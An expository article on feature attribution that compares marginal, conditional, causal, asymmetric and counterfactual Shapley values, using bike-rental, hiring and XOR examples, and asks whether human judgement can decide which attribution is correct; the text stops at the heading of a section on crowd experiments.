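# Human judgement as a benchmark for feature attribution: do causal Shapley values match what people consider correct?

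## What feature attributions claim, and two senses in which they can be right

Feature attribution is a way to explain a single prediction made by a machine-learning model. The model makes its prediction from a list of inputs, called features, such as the income and debts used to predict an applicant's credit score. An attribution assigns each feature a number that represents how much it contributed to the prediction. Analysts want attributions because many common models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complicated for anyone to see directly why they made a particular prediction.

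There are dozens of attribution methods, and they often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). One way to choose among the methods is to ask people which division of credit among the features is correct. How much their answers can settle depends on what the attributions are meant to measure and exactly what the researcher asks.

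*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) describes a model trained on bike-share records from Washington, D.C., for 2011 and 2012. The model predicts the number of rentals from the date (days since January 2011 and time of year) and the weather (temperature, how warm it feels, wind speed and humidity). For 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13 °C, it predicted 6,241 rentals. How much did the temperature and the season each contribute to that number?

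The question needs a point of comparison. Heskes and colleagues start from the average prediction over all the data, $f_0$, and require the contributions $\phi_i$ of the $n$ features to add up to the gap between that average and the prediction $f(x)$:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i$$

So an attribution explains a difference. Merrick and Taly (2019) point out in *The Explanation Game* that an attribution explains an input in contrast to a set of reference inputs, and that a different reference set gives a different explanation. The December prediction might be unremarkable compared with an average day of the year but high compared with an average day in December.

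Even with the reference fixed, the equation constrains only the sum of the attributions. For a model with two features, any two numbers with the right sum would satisfy it.

### The Shapley value

The best-known way to fix the split comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together might share it. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. Describe a game by a function $v$ that gives, for every set $S$ of players, the amount $v(S)$ that those players would earn without the others. Now let the players arrive one at a time, and credit each player with the amount by which the total rises on arrival. That amount depends on who is already there, so take the average over all possible orders of arrival. This average is the player's Shapley value. For a player $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ players, it is

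$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is what $i$ adds to the set $S$. The fraction in front of it is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$, because there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the players before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after.

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to what the whole group earns. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who would add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them. The null-player axiom gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any set. Additivity requires that when two games with the same players are added together, each player's share equals the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. Averaging over orders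 with unequal weights keeps all of these axioms except symmetry, which *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives up to put causes before their effects.

In feature attribution, the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. Merrick and Taly give a small example in which a moving company's model scores applicants 1 (hire) or 0 (don't hire) from two yes-or-no features, whether the applicant is male and whether the applicant lifts well. In the pool of applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The model recommends exactly the men who lift well. Each of these men scores 1 and the pool's average score is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between his two features.

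The calculation needs a value $v(S)$ for each set of features $S$. Suppose this value is the average score when the features in $S$ have this man's values and the rest take theirs from the whole pool.

- With neither feature fixed, the average is 0.5.
- With only "male" fixed it is still 0.5, because half the pool lifts well.
- With only "good lifter" fixed it is 0.9, because 90% of the pool is male.
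- With both fixed it is 1.

If "male" comes first, it adds 0 and "good lifter" then adds 0.5. If "good lifter" comes first, it adds 0.4 and "male" then adds 0.1. The averages are 0.05 for "male" and 0.45 for "good lifter".

The hiring rule needs both features and treats them alike, yet one gets nine times the credit of the other. The symmetry axiom still holds because it is a condition on $v$, and in this game the two features have different values on their own. Nearly everyone in the pool is a man, so fixing "male" hardly changes the average score. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, regard this sort of result as a failure of symmetry because they apply the condition to the model $f$. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, see no problem, arguing that a value further from its own average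 does contribute more to the prediction being far from average.

### The value function is a choice

The model in the example needs both inputs, so it can't make a prediction from "male, lifting unknown". The example therefore relied on an unstated rule for what the prediction is when only some of the features are known. This rule is called the value function. Shapley's axioms don't determine it, so somebody has to choose it.

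Two versions dominate. The marginal value function, used in the calculation above, draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, whatever the known features are:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the features outside $S$, over which one averages. The conditional value function draws the unknown features from their distribution among cases that share the known values:

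$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

When features are independent of one another, the two give the same result. When features are correlated, the resulting marginal Shapley values and conditional Shapley values can differ greatly. Merrick and Taly show this with a second hiring model, which recommends every man and no women, and ignores lifting ability. Every good lifter in the pool is a man, so the average score is 1 among good lifters, against 0.9 in the whole pool. Under the conditional rule, "good lifter" therefore adds 0.1 whenever it is added first, and it ends up with as much credit as "male". The table gives their figures for both models under these two value functions and a third, which treats every combination of features as equally likely.

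| Applicants the model recommends | Source of the unknown values | Credit to "male" | Credit to "good lifter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who lift well | Marginal | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Men who lift well | Conditional | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Men who lift well | All combinations equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| All men | Marginal | 0.10 | 0 |
| All men | Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All men | All combinations equally likely | 0.50 | 0 |

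All six rows are exact Shapley values and satisfy all four axioms.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general pattern for a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, whose features have mean zero, variance one and correlation $\rho$. The conditional Shapley value of the first feature is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2)\,x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta_1\,(x_1 - \rho x_2)$$

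The first term comes from the order in which this feature is added first, the second from the order in which it is added last. The marginal Shapley value is $\beta_1 x_1$. If $\beta_1 = 0$, the model does not use the first feature, and its marginal value is zero, but its conditional value is $\rho\beta_2 x_1/2$. In a bike model of this kind that used only temperature, conditional Shapley values would still give credit to season, to the extent that season and temperature are correlated.

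Sundararajan and Najmi reconcile this with the null-player axiom by distinguishing $v$ from the model $f$. The axioms hold for $v$, which under the conditional rule depends on the data as well as on $f$. A feature that never enters $f$ can still change $v$, and then it isn't a null player. On records of 442 diabetes patients, they fitted a linear model that used only three of the ten features, and the conditional Shapley values of the other seven were not zero.

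Whether this counts against conditional values depends on what one wants to know. Learning that an applicant lifts well helps to predict the men-only model's score, but taking up weightlifting wouldn't help an applicant. Marginal values have a different drawback, because they depend on the model's behaviour for combinations of features that may never occur, such as Rozenfeld's example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. In the hiring case, the marginal calculation has to score women who lift well, although the pool contains none. Conditional values avoid such inputs but require an estimate of how the features depend on one another, which the data often can't support. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an extreme case in which each of an input's values is unique in the data. Conditioning on any single feature then leaves only that input, so whichever feature comes first gets all the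 credit. Averaging over all orderings therefore gives every feature the same share, whatever the model does.

The field has not settled on either version. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced the popular SHAP method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined SHAP values by the conditional rule but approximated them by assuming that features are independent, which in effect gives the marginal version. Janzing and colleagues replied that the approximation was the right definition. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal one. A common compromise, which *ExplainerPFN* (2026) traces to work by Chen and colleagues in 2020, is to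 call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers.

### Causes, interventions and confounders

Part of the dispute is about causation. Season affects temperature and not the reverse, but data alone show only that the two are correlated. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to distinguish causation from correlation. The expression $do(X = x)$ means that someone sets $X$ to the value $x$ from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this operation deletes every arrow into $X$ and leaves the rest in place.

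Suppose a thermometer in Washington reads 25 °C. It is probably summer, so the distribution of the season given the observation, $P(\text{season} \mid \text{temp} = 25)$, puts most of the probability on the summer months. Now suppose that someone could heat the whole city to 25 °C. The temperature would then give no information about the season, so $P(\text{season} \mid do(\text{temp} = 25))$ is the overall distribution of the season, $P(\text{season})$. But if someone could switch the season to summer, the temperature would rise, because temperature depends on the season.

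Two variables can also go together when neither affects the other. A confounder is a common cause of both. Heskes and colleagues use obesity and sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops and starts during sleep, and imagine that a genetic predisposition leads to each. On that assumption, learning that a person is obese makes apnoea more likely, but changing the person's weight would leave the risk of apnoea as it was. (They add that the more usual view has obesity and apnoea each making the other worse, in which case changing the weight would matter.)

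One can apply the do-operator to a model's features in two ways. Janzing and colleagues apply it to the model's inputs, which they distinguish from the real-world features that those inputs record. Typing a different temperature into the program does not change what the program receives as the date. Setting some inputs therefore leaves the distribution of the others untouched:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

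The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which is why much of the literature calls marginal Shapley values "interventional". Heskes and colleagues choose not to make the distinction. They apply the operator to the features as they are in the world, where setting the season changes the temperature. This gives different values, called causal Shapley values.

### Faithful to the model, plausible to people

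Because there are several exact answers, "right" needs a definition. The most relevant distinction comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model arrives at its prediction, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing.

An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that has learned from human-written justifications to write one for each decision. Its justifications will tend to sound right, but nothing ties them to what the rest of the system did. They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. They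 also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses some information and would fail a strict test.

A year later, Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* restated faithfulness in causal terms. It calls a method faithful if it accurately describes causal information about the process behind a decision. It calls an explanation plausible if it is convincing about a prediction, even if the model was wrong or the explanation is unfaithful.

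Attributions fit the definition of faithfulness a little awkwardly. A conditional Shapley value can be exactly right about $v$ and still credit a feature that the model never uses. It will mislead someone who thinks it describes how the model computes its output, but not someone who thinks it describes what we can infer about the output from the feature.

Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 paper also says that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality. Such judgements measure plausibility. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, they argue, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

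### What a study asks, and what its participants know

Researchers studying human judgement can ask people at least three different questions, and the answers may differ even for a single prediction. Suppose the December forecast had come from a model that used only temperature.

The question "What does this model do?" is about the function $f$, and the answer is that the prediction depends on temperature alone. A researcher might ask what the model would predict at 20 °C on the same date. In a related test called forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg credit to Doshi-Velez and Kim, participants see an input and an explanation but not the model, and have to guess the model's output.

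The question "What caused this outcome in the world?" is about people in Washington and their bikes. Season is part of the answer if it helped make the day as cool as it was. Things that no feature records, such as a street festival, may also be part of the answer, which holds even if the model's forecast was far off. Janzing and colleagues warn against confusing this question with the question about the model's output, because that output is not a property of the outside world, and what the model predicts may itself cause the features. For example, a disease causes the symptoms from which a program predicts it.

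The question "Which explanation do you find convincing?" measures a participant's reaction to the explanation itself, which is plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. A participant might prefer an explanation that mentions the season because it makes a better story, or one that leaves the season out because it is shorter.

Studies also differ in how much their participants know about the model. In some, participants know the function it computes. Under the first hiring rule, for example, the company hires only men who lift well. A participant who has read this rule knows what the model would do with any applicant, and only has to judge how to divide the credit between the two features.

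In other studies, participants cannot see the function the model computes. They read a film review, perhaps with a neural network's verdict on it, and mark the words they think matter, based on their own view of the task. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that such labels carry people's beliefs about what the model should do. In their invented example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short, and a classifier wrongly marks the review as negative. A person asked to justify that verdict would point to "disappointed", but the classifier had picked up a correlation between negative reviews and the word "Iran".

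## How causal Shapley values divide credit, and why people were expected to agree

Causal Shapley values differ from marginal and conditional ones only in the value function. Heskes and colleagues define it as

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

The value $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when the features in $S$ are set to their observed values and the other features respond as they would in the world. In the bike example, the value of "season" alone is the average prediction over winter weather, and the value of "temperature" alone is the average prediction over all seasons at the observed temperature.

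The rest of the calculation stays the same, and all four of Shapley's axioms hold. A feature the model never uses can still receive credit, as under the conditional rule, but here only by changing a feature the model does use.

### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose someone has already set the features in $S$ and now sets feature $i$ as well. Let $R$ be the features that remain unknown. The average prediction can change for two reasons: the model receives the actual value $x_i$ in place of a range of possible values, and the features in $R$ may change in response. Heskes and colleagues separate the two by making the change in steps:

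$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)\bigr]$$

$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S, x_i)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)\bigr]$$

Here $do(x_S)$ is short for $do(X_S = x_S)$. Adding the two lines cancels their shared term and leaves $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the amount that feature $i$ adds to $S$. Averaging each line over the orders in which features can arrive gives every feature a direct and an indirect part.

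For marginal Shapley values, the indirect part is always zero because the distribution of the unknown features never depends on the known ones. Heskes and colleagues object that this leaves out root causes, such as genetic markers, that work mainly through other features.

### Three divisions of one prediction

To see how the methods differ, take a linear model that happens to ignore its first feature:

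$$f(x_1, x_2) = \beta x_2$$

Let $X_1$ be the season and $X_2$ the temperature, both centred to have mean zero. In season $x_1$, the expected temperature is $\alpha x_1$. The average prediction is zero, so the whole prediction, $\beta x_2$, is left to divide between the two features.

Because the model uses only temperature, every method gives the same average prediction in most cases. It is 0 when nothing is known and $\beta x_2$ when the temperature is known, whether or not the season is known too. The methods differ only in $v(\{1\})$, the average prediction when only the season is known. The marginal rule keeps the temperature at its year-round distribution, so $v(\{1\}) = 0$. The conditional rule uses the temperatures seen in that season, so $v(\{1\}) = \alpha\beta x_1$. The causal rule also gives $\alpha\beta x_1$, because setting the season changes the temperature.

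The split also depends on the order in which the features arrive. If the season comes first, it gets $v(\{1\})$ and the temperature gets the rest, $\beta x_2 - v(\{1\})$. If the temperature comes first, it gets $\beta x_2$ and the season gets nothing. So there are three possible results.

| Pattern | How it arises | Credit to $X_1$ | Credit to $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | $v(\{1\}) = 0$ | $0$ | $\beta x_2$ |
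| Evenly split | $v(\{1\}) = \alpha\beta x_1$, averaged over both orders | $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\beta x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\beta x_1$ |
| Root cause | $v(\{1\}) = \alpha\beta x_1$, with $X_1$ always first | $\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\beta x_2 - \alpha\beta x_1$ |

The model does not use $X_1$, so any credit to $X_1$ is indirect, while all the credit to $X_2$ is direct. "Evenly split" means that the two features share the indirect effect $\alpha\beta x_1$ equally, not that they get equal credit for the prediction.

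The pattern a method produces can depend on why the features are correlated. Heskes and colleagues consider four causal structures that would all produce the same data. In a chain, $X_1$ affects $X_2$, as season affects temperature. In a fork, $X_2$ affects $X_1$; their example is a model of hotel occupancy that uses the season ($X_2$) and ignores the temperature ($X_1$). In the confounder case, a third factor affects both features, as in the example of obesity and sleep apnoea. In a cycle, each feature affects the other. Asymmetric Shapley values have two columns in the table because either value function can be used with restricted orders. The paper *Asymmetric Shapley values* uses the conditional one.

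| Structure | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Direct only | Evenly split | Root cause | Evenly split | Root cause |
| Fork | Direct only | Evenly split | Direct only | Direct only | Direct only |
| Confounder | Direct only | Evenly split | Evenly split | Direct only | Direct only |
| Cycle | Direct only | Evenly split | Evenly split | Evenly split | Evenly split |

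Marginal and conditional values are the same in all four rows, since neither uses causal information. Causal values change from row to row. In the confounder case, setting $X_1$ does not change $X_2$, so $X_1$ gets no credit. Asymmetric conditional values do credit $X_1$ in this case, because neither feature comes first in the causal order and the conditional rule then treats a confounder like a cycle.

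Causal and conditional Shapley values are identical for the chain. If people split credit evenly in a chain, that would be evidence against the marginal rule, but it would not favour the causal rule over the conditional one. The confounder case would distinguish the causal rule from the conditional rule.

Heskes and colleagues require the analyst to supply the causal structure as a partial order, a sequence of groups of features in which earlier groups may affect later ones. For each group, the analyst also specifies whether its members are correlated because of a common cause or because they affect one another. When all the features are in one group, the causal values equal the marginal values if the correlations come from a common cause, and the conditional values if the features affect one another. Much of the dispute between the two older methods therefore becomes a question about how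 the features are causally related, which the analyst has to answer before calculating anything.

### Two days at the same temperature

Heskes and colleagues ask readers to imagine two days at 13 °C, one in autumn and one in winter. To illustrate what each method gives, we can use invented numbers, with $\beta = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.8$. Let both days have temperature $x_2 = -0.2$, slightly below the yearly average, and let the season be $x_1 = -1$ on the winter day and $x_1 = 0.25$ on the autumn day. The model predicts $100 \times (-0.2) = -20$ on both days, or 20 fewer rentals than average.

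| Method | Winter: season | Winter: temperature | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Symmetric causal | −40 | +20 | +10 | −30 |
| Asymmetric causal | −80 | +60 | +20 | −40 |

The asymmetric row credits the season with the prediction expected for that season, and the temperature with the difference on the actual day. In winter, the expected temperature is $0.8 \times (-1) = -0.8$, which gives a prediction of −80. The actual day is 0.6 warmer, which adds 60. In autumn, the expected temperature is +0.2, which gives a prediction of +20, but the day is 0.4 colder, which subtracts 40. The symmetric causal row is the average of the asymmetric and marginal rows, because when the temperature comes first, it gets the full −20 and the season gets zero, as in the marginal row.

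On the winter day, even the sign of the temperature's contribution depends on the method. The marginal values give it a negative contribution because the temperature was below the yearly average, while both kinds of causal values give it a positive one because the day was mild for winter. The model treats the two days identically and would do so whatever the season, so the differences between the winter and autumn columns come entirely from facts about the weather.

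To compare marginal and causal Shapley values, Heskes and colleagues trained an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, on 80% of the bike-share records and explained its predictions for the other 20%. They assumed that the date features may affect the weather features but not the reverse, and they approximated the feature distribution as multivariate normal. Across the test days, marginal values put most of the credit on temperature, while causal values gave the season much more credit for high rental numbers in summer and low ones in winter.

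Heskes and colleagues then compared 3 December 2012, when the model predicted 6,241 rentals, with 10 October, when the temperature was nearly the same and the model predicted 6,117. Both the temperature and the prediction were low for a day in October and high for a day in December. The marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, while the asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season. The symmetric causal values fell in between, which Heskes and colleagues call the more natural explanation.

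A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper by Heskes and colleagues, wrote that two predictions, with attributions for two features each, are not strong evidence for the method. Another reviewer asked why causal values should give the season less credit than asymmetric ones do, when the temperature was nearly the same on both days and the season was what differed. That is a fair question, and the figures don't answer it. They show that the methods give different results, which the algebra already shows, but it was Heskes and colleagues who judged one result more natural. The marginal explanation is also a reasonable account of what the model did, since the model made nearly the same prediction at nearly the same temperature.

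The size of the difference depends on how strongly the features affect one another. In the paper's supplement, Heskes and colleagues trained a small neural network to separate healthy people from patients with early Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. One feature was the number of copies of APOE4, a gene variant that affects another feature, the level of the protein amyloid beta. The features were weakly related, and the marginal and symmetric causal values were similar. The asymmetric values put more weight on the gene. On data like these, human judgements would have to be very precise to favour causal values over marginal ones.

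### When the model uses both features

So far the model has ignored the season. Sijben (2020), in *Causal Shapley values for interpretable machine learning*, a master's thesis that Heskes supervised, gives an example in which the model uses the cause as well as the effect. Two features each take the value 0 or 1. The first is 1 half of the time, and the second always copies it. The model averages them:

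$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$$

When both features are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½, so the two features share ½ of credit. Marginal Shapley values give each feature ¼. Conditional Shapley values do too, because knowing either feature's value also gives the other's, and the two features are interchangeable.

Causal values are ⅜ for the first feature and ⅛ for the second. Setting the first feature to 1 also makes the second 1, which raises the average prediction from ½ to 1. In this order the first feature gets ½ and the second gets 0. Setting the second feature to 1 does nothing to the first, which is still 1 only half of the time, so the average rises only to ¾. In this order each feature gets ¼. The average over the two orders is ⅜ and ⅛. (Asymmetric values use only the cause-first order and would give ½ and 0.)

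Causal and conditional values differ here, unlike in the chain with an unused cause. Sijben writes that it "seems fair" to give the first feature more, since it influences the output both directly and through the second. That is one person's intuition, and someone else might find equal shares fair because the two inputs have identical roles in the formula.

Another of Sijben's examples has three features. The first determines the third, which is the only one the model uses. The second is correlated with the first because they share an unobserved common cause. When all three are 1, there is again ½ to divide. Marginal values give it all to the third feature, and conditional values give ⅙ to each. Causal values give ¼ each to the first and third and nothing to the second. Sijben finds this division the most logical because the second feature has no effect and is only correlated with one that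 does.

### The case that people would agree

In their discussion, Heskes and colleagues say that their approach "fits well with natural human understanding and expectations". They collected no human judgements. They rely on work in psychology and philosophy, and any prediction about Shapley values has to be inferred from that work.

They begin by claiming that people reason about their surroundings in causal terms and that explanations often mention causes. They also cite a 2012 study by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues reporting that people's attributions depend strongly on how they think the causes relate to each other and to the effect. They infer that an explanation will seem wrong if it treats season and temperature as unrelated. That may hold for people explaining why few others cycled, but someone who has read that a program uses only the temperature might well point to the temperature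 alone.

Heskes and colleagues base their main argument on norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller published in 1986. According to this theory, people explain an event by contrasting it with a more normal alternative, and what they consider normal depends on the context. Shapley values also rest on a contrast, as Merrick and Taly had noted, and the distribution used to fill in an unknown feature serves as the norm. Marginal values compare a temperature of 13 °C with the whole year's temperatures, whatever the season. Heskes and colleagues call this norm simplistic and counterintuitive, since 13 °C is warm for winter.

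The argument makes it plausible that people would judge a winter temperature by winter standards, but it gives less support to the particular numbers. Someone who always judged the temperature by the standards of its season would credit it with +60 on the winter day, which is the asymmetric value. The symmetric value of +20 is an average over two orders, one using the seasonal norm and the other the yearly norm, and norm theory as Heskes and colleagues describe it gives no reason to take that average. The theory also gives no reason to prefer causal values to conditional ones in this example, where the two are equal.

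*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) draws a different lesson from norm theory, taking its primary observation to be that people prefer abnormal causes to normal ones. On that reading, the unusual warmth of the winter day should attract attention rather than the ordinary fact that it was winter.

Heskes and colleagues defend averaging over both orders with a theory, which they trace to the philosopher David Lewis, that people judge causation by sampling different possible scenarios. They treat the two orders as two scenarios, one in which someone sets the season first and one in which someone sets the temperature first. A reviewer who otherwise liked the paper's psychological references found this step "entirely confusing" and asked why sampling counterfactuals should correspond to averaging over orders. The objection is sound,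 because a person could imagine many ways a day might have gone differently without imagining that someone fixed the temperature and then chose a season to go with it.

For chains of events in time, they cite 1997 work by the psychologist Barbara Spellman as suggesting that people give most of the credit or blame to the root cause. They say this tendency seems closer to the asymmetric causal values.

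So the psychological argument supports two predictions. If people sample over orders, the winter day should get −40 and +20. If they favour root causes, it should get values nearer to −80 and +60. Heskes and colleagues say that the better choice may depend on the context, and that asymmetric values may be preferable where there is a clear order in time. The bike example seems to meet that criterion, since the season comes before the day's weather, yet they call the symmetric result more natural. Unlike marginal values, both predictions give the season some credit.

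Heskes and colleagues call for user studies to confirm how far the explanations meet practitioners' needs in real settings. That is a broader question than whether people would divide credit in the same proportions, since a practitioner might find an explanation useful without agreeing with its numbers. The paper's most enthusiastic reviewer was interested in the narrower question, and looked forward to seeing in future work "how the comparison to human subjects' judgments will work out".

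### Explaining the program or explaining the world

Janzing and colleagues use the same do-operator but reach the opposite conclusion. They apply it to the program's inputs rather than to the features in the world, which yields marginal Shapley values. The only causal fact required is that the inputs cause the output, so they don't need a causal diagram of the features.

Both sides accept one example as an argument against conditional values. Janzing and colleagues describe two features that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and a model that copies one and ignores the other. When both features are 1, conditional values give the ignored feature ¼, and marginal values give it nothing. Sijben repeats the example and assumes that a common cause makes the features equal. Under that assumption, causal values also give the ignored feature nothing.

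But Sijben also has a version with the same data and the same kind of model in which the ignored feature determines the one the model uses. In this version, the ignored feature's causal Shapley value is ¼. Janzing and colleagues would still give it zero, because the model has not changed. The disagreement is over whether a causal link between two features in the world belongs in an explanation of a model that uses only one of them.

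Each answer is right for the question it addresses, so no experiment on human judgement could show that either is wrong. If the aim is faithfulness to the function $f$, giving the season a credit of −40 on the winter day is misleading, because the model never uses the season. But leaving the season out makes the explanation incomplete if the aim is to say how the state of the world led to this prediction. One reviewer of Heskes and colleagues made this point in defence of Janzing's paper, arguing that its scope was understanding an algorithm rather than causal relations in the real world. An experiment could find out which question people think they are answering when asked to divide the credit for a prediction.

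Another reviewer questioned the definition. Earlier methods hold features out to simulate how the model would behave without them, and the reviewer asked why one should also intervene on the features that are held in. The reviewer objected that the paper assumed there was a good answer without arguing for it, and kept a low opinion of the paper mainly for that reason, but did not claim that no good answer existed.

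A possible answer is that the intervention separates influence from mere correlation, which would matter to someone asking what would happen if a feature changed in the world. The answer is weaker for someone asking how the program works, because the marginal rule already gives no credit to features that are merely correlated.

### Giving the root cause all the credit

*Asymmetric Shapley values* argues for putting causes first with the example of a feature that completely determines another. The two features then carry the same information about the prediction, so the symmetry axiom forces them to share the credit equally. The paper suggests that if we know which feature is the cause, we might want to give it all the credit and the other none.

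The paper applies this to a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and places age, sex, native country and race before features such as education, occupation and marital status. Averaged over the data, sex has a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value of any feature. Knowing a person's sex helps predict the later features, and the asymmetric calculation gives sex the credit for that.

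The same paper also uses the reverse order in a simulated admissions process, placing the choice of department before gender to find out whether gender makes any difference once the department is known. The value for gender is zero when gender matters only through the choice of department. It is positive in a second simulation, in which men at the university recommend other men more often than they recommend women. This is a sensible test for discrimination, but it means the method can favour either the root cause or the most immediate one, depending on the user's purpose.

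Reviewers of *Asymmetric Shapley values* raised this issue. One complained that readers would not know when or why to use either order. Another could see why the method moves credit to earlier features but not why the result is a better explanation. A third described a model that has not learned that one feature causes another and treats the two equally. Asymmetric values would still give the cause more credit, and the reviewer asked whether the explanation would then be wrong. The same reviewer thought the method could be useful to someone who wants to change an input to get a different result.

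The summary of the reviews of Heskes and colleagues' paper includes a request for examples more complex than bike rental in which giving all the credit to the root cause is not preferable. The published paper has one clear example of this kind, but it is simpler than the bike data.

The example uses the XOR function, which returns 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1 and otherwise returns 0. Suppose all four combinations are equally common, so the average output is ½, and both inputs are 0. The output is then 0, which is ½ below average, so the inputs have −½ to share. Learning the first input leaves the expected output at ½, because the other input is equally likely to make it 0 or 1. The input learned second therefore gets the full −½, and averaging over the two orders gives each input −¼.

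Now suppose that the analyst draws an arrow from the first input to the second but gives it zero strength, so that setting the first input has no effect on the second. Marginal, conditional and symmetric causal values all stay at −¼ each. The asymmetric values jump to 0 and −½, because only one order is left. Heskes and colleagues also vary the strength of the arrow. If $\epsilon$ measures how much more often the inputs agree than differ, the values for this case are

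| Method | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric causal | $-\tfrac{1}{4}$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon - \tfrac{1}{4}$ |
| Asymmetric | $0$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon - \tfrac{1}{2}$ |

As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, the symmetric causal values each approach −¼, but the asymmetric ones don't. Heskes and colleagues trained 100 networks on 100 data points each, for a range of strengths, and found the same jump in the values computed from those networks.

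An analyst who wrongly suspects a slight influence between two features can therefore greatly change their asymmetric values. This happens only in models where the effect of one feature depends on another. In the linear bike example, the root-cause credit $\alpha\beta x_1$ shrinks smoothly to zero along with $\alpha$. People probably wouldn't reassign all the credit on hearing of an influence too weak to matter, but nobody in this exchange tested that.

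### Credit for what would have happened otherwise

Causal Shapley values use the average effect of setting a feature, but the facts of a case sometimes show that the feature made no difference in that case. Lee and colleagues propose counterfactual Shapley values, which are based on what the outcome of a particular case would have been if its features had been different, given everything observed about the case, including the actual outcome.

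In one invented example, half of the students have good study habits, which nobody records, and only those students sleep well before an exam. A quarter of all students score high whatever they do, and another quarter score low whatever they do. The rest score high if they sleep well, have good habits, or both. A student does well in the class exactly when the exam score is high.

Alice slept well, scored high and did well. If someone made every student sleep well, 75% would do well, compared with 50% now. Sleep therefore adds 0.25 when it is considered before the exam score and nothing when it is considered after, and the average of the two, 0.125, is its causal Shapley value. But Alice slept well, so she must have good study habits, and with those habits she would have scored just as high after a bad night. Her counterfactual value for sleep is therefore 0, and the exam score gets all of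 the credit.

In another example, a flu shot cuts the risk of flu from 91% to 1% and never causes flu. Alice has the shot and gets flu anyway. The interventional calculation gives the shot a value of −0.81 for her illness, because the shot lowers the risk so much on average. The counterfactual value is 0, because she would have caught flu without the shot too.

Lee and colleagues present these zeros as the intuitive answers. In their experiments with image classifiers, they judge the attributions against the expectations of two fictional engineers, so here too they rely on their own intuition instead of evidence from people. Their method also requires more knowledge. They prove that when all the variables are binary, observational data alone give no information about the counterfactual values, so users have to know or assume something about the mechanism.

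The revision does not change the prediction for the bike example. For a linear model of a chain, Lee and colleagues derive a formula that gives the same credit as the symmetric causal formula, so the winter day still gets −40 for the season and +20 for the temperature.

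## Crowd experiments in which people divide credit for a known outcome

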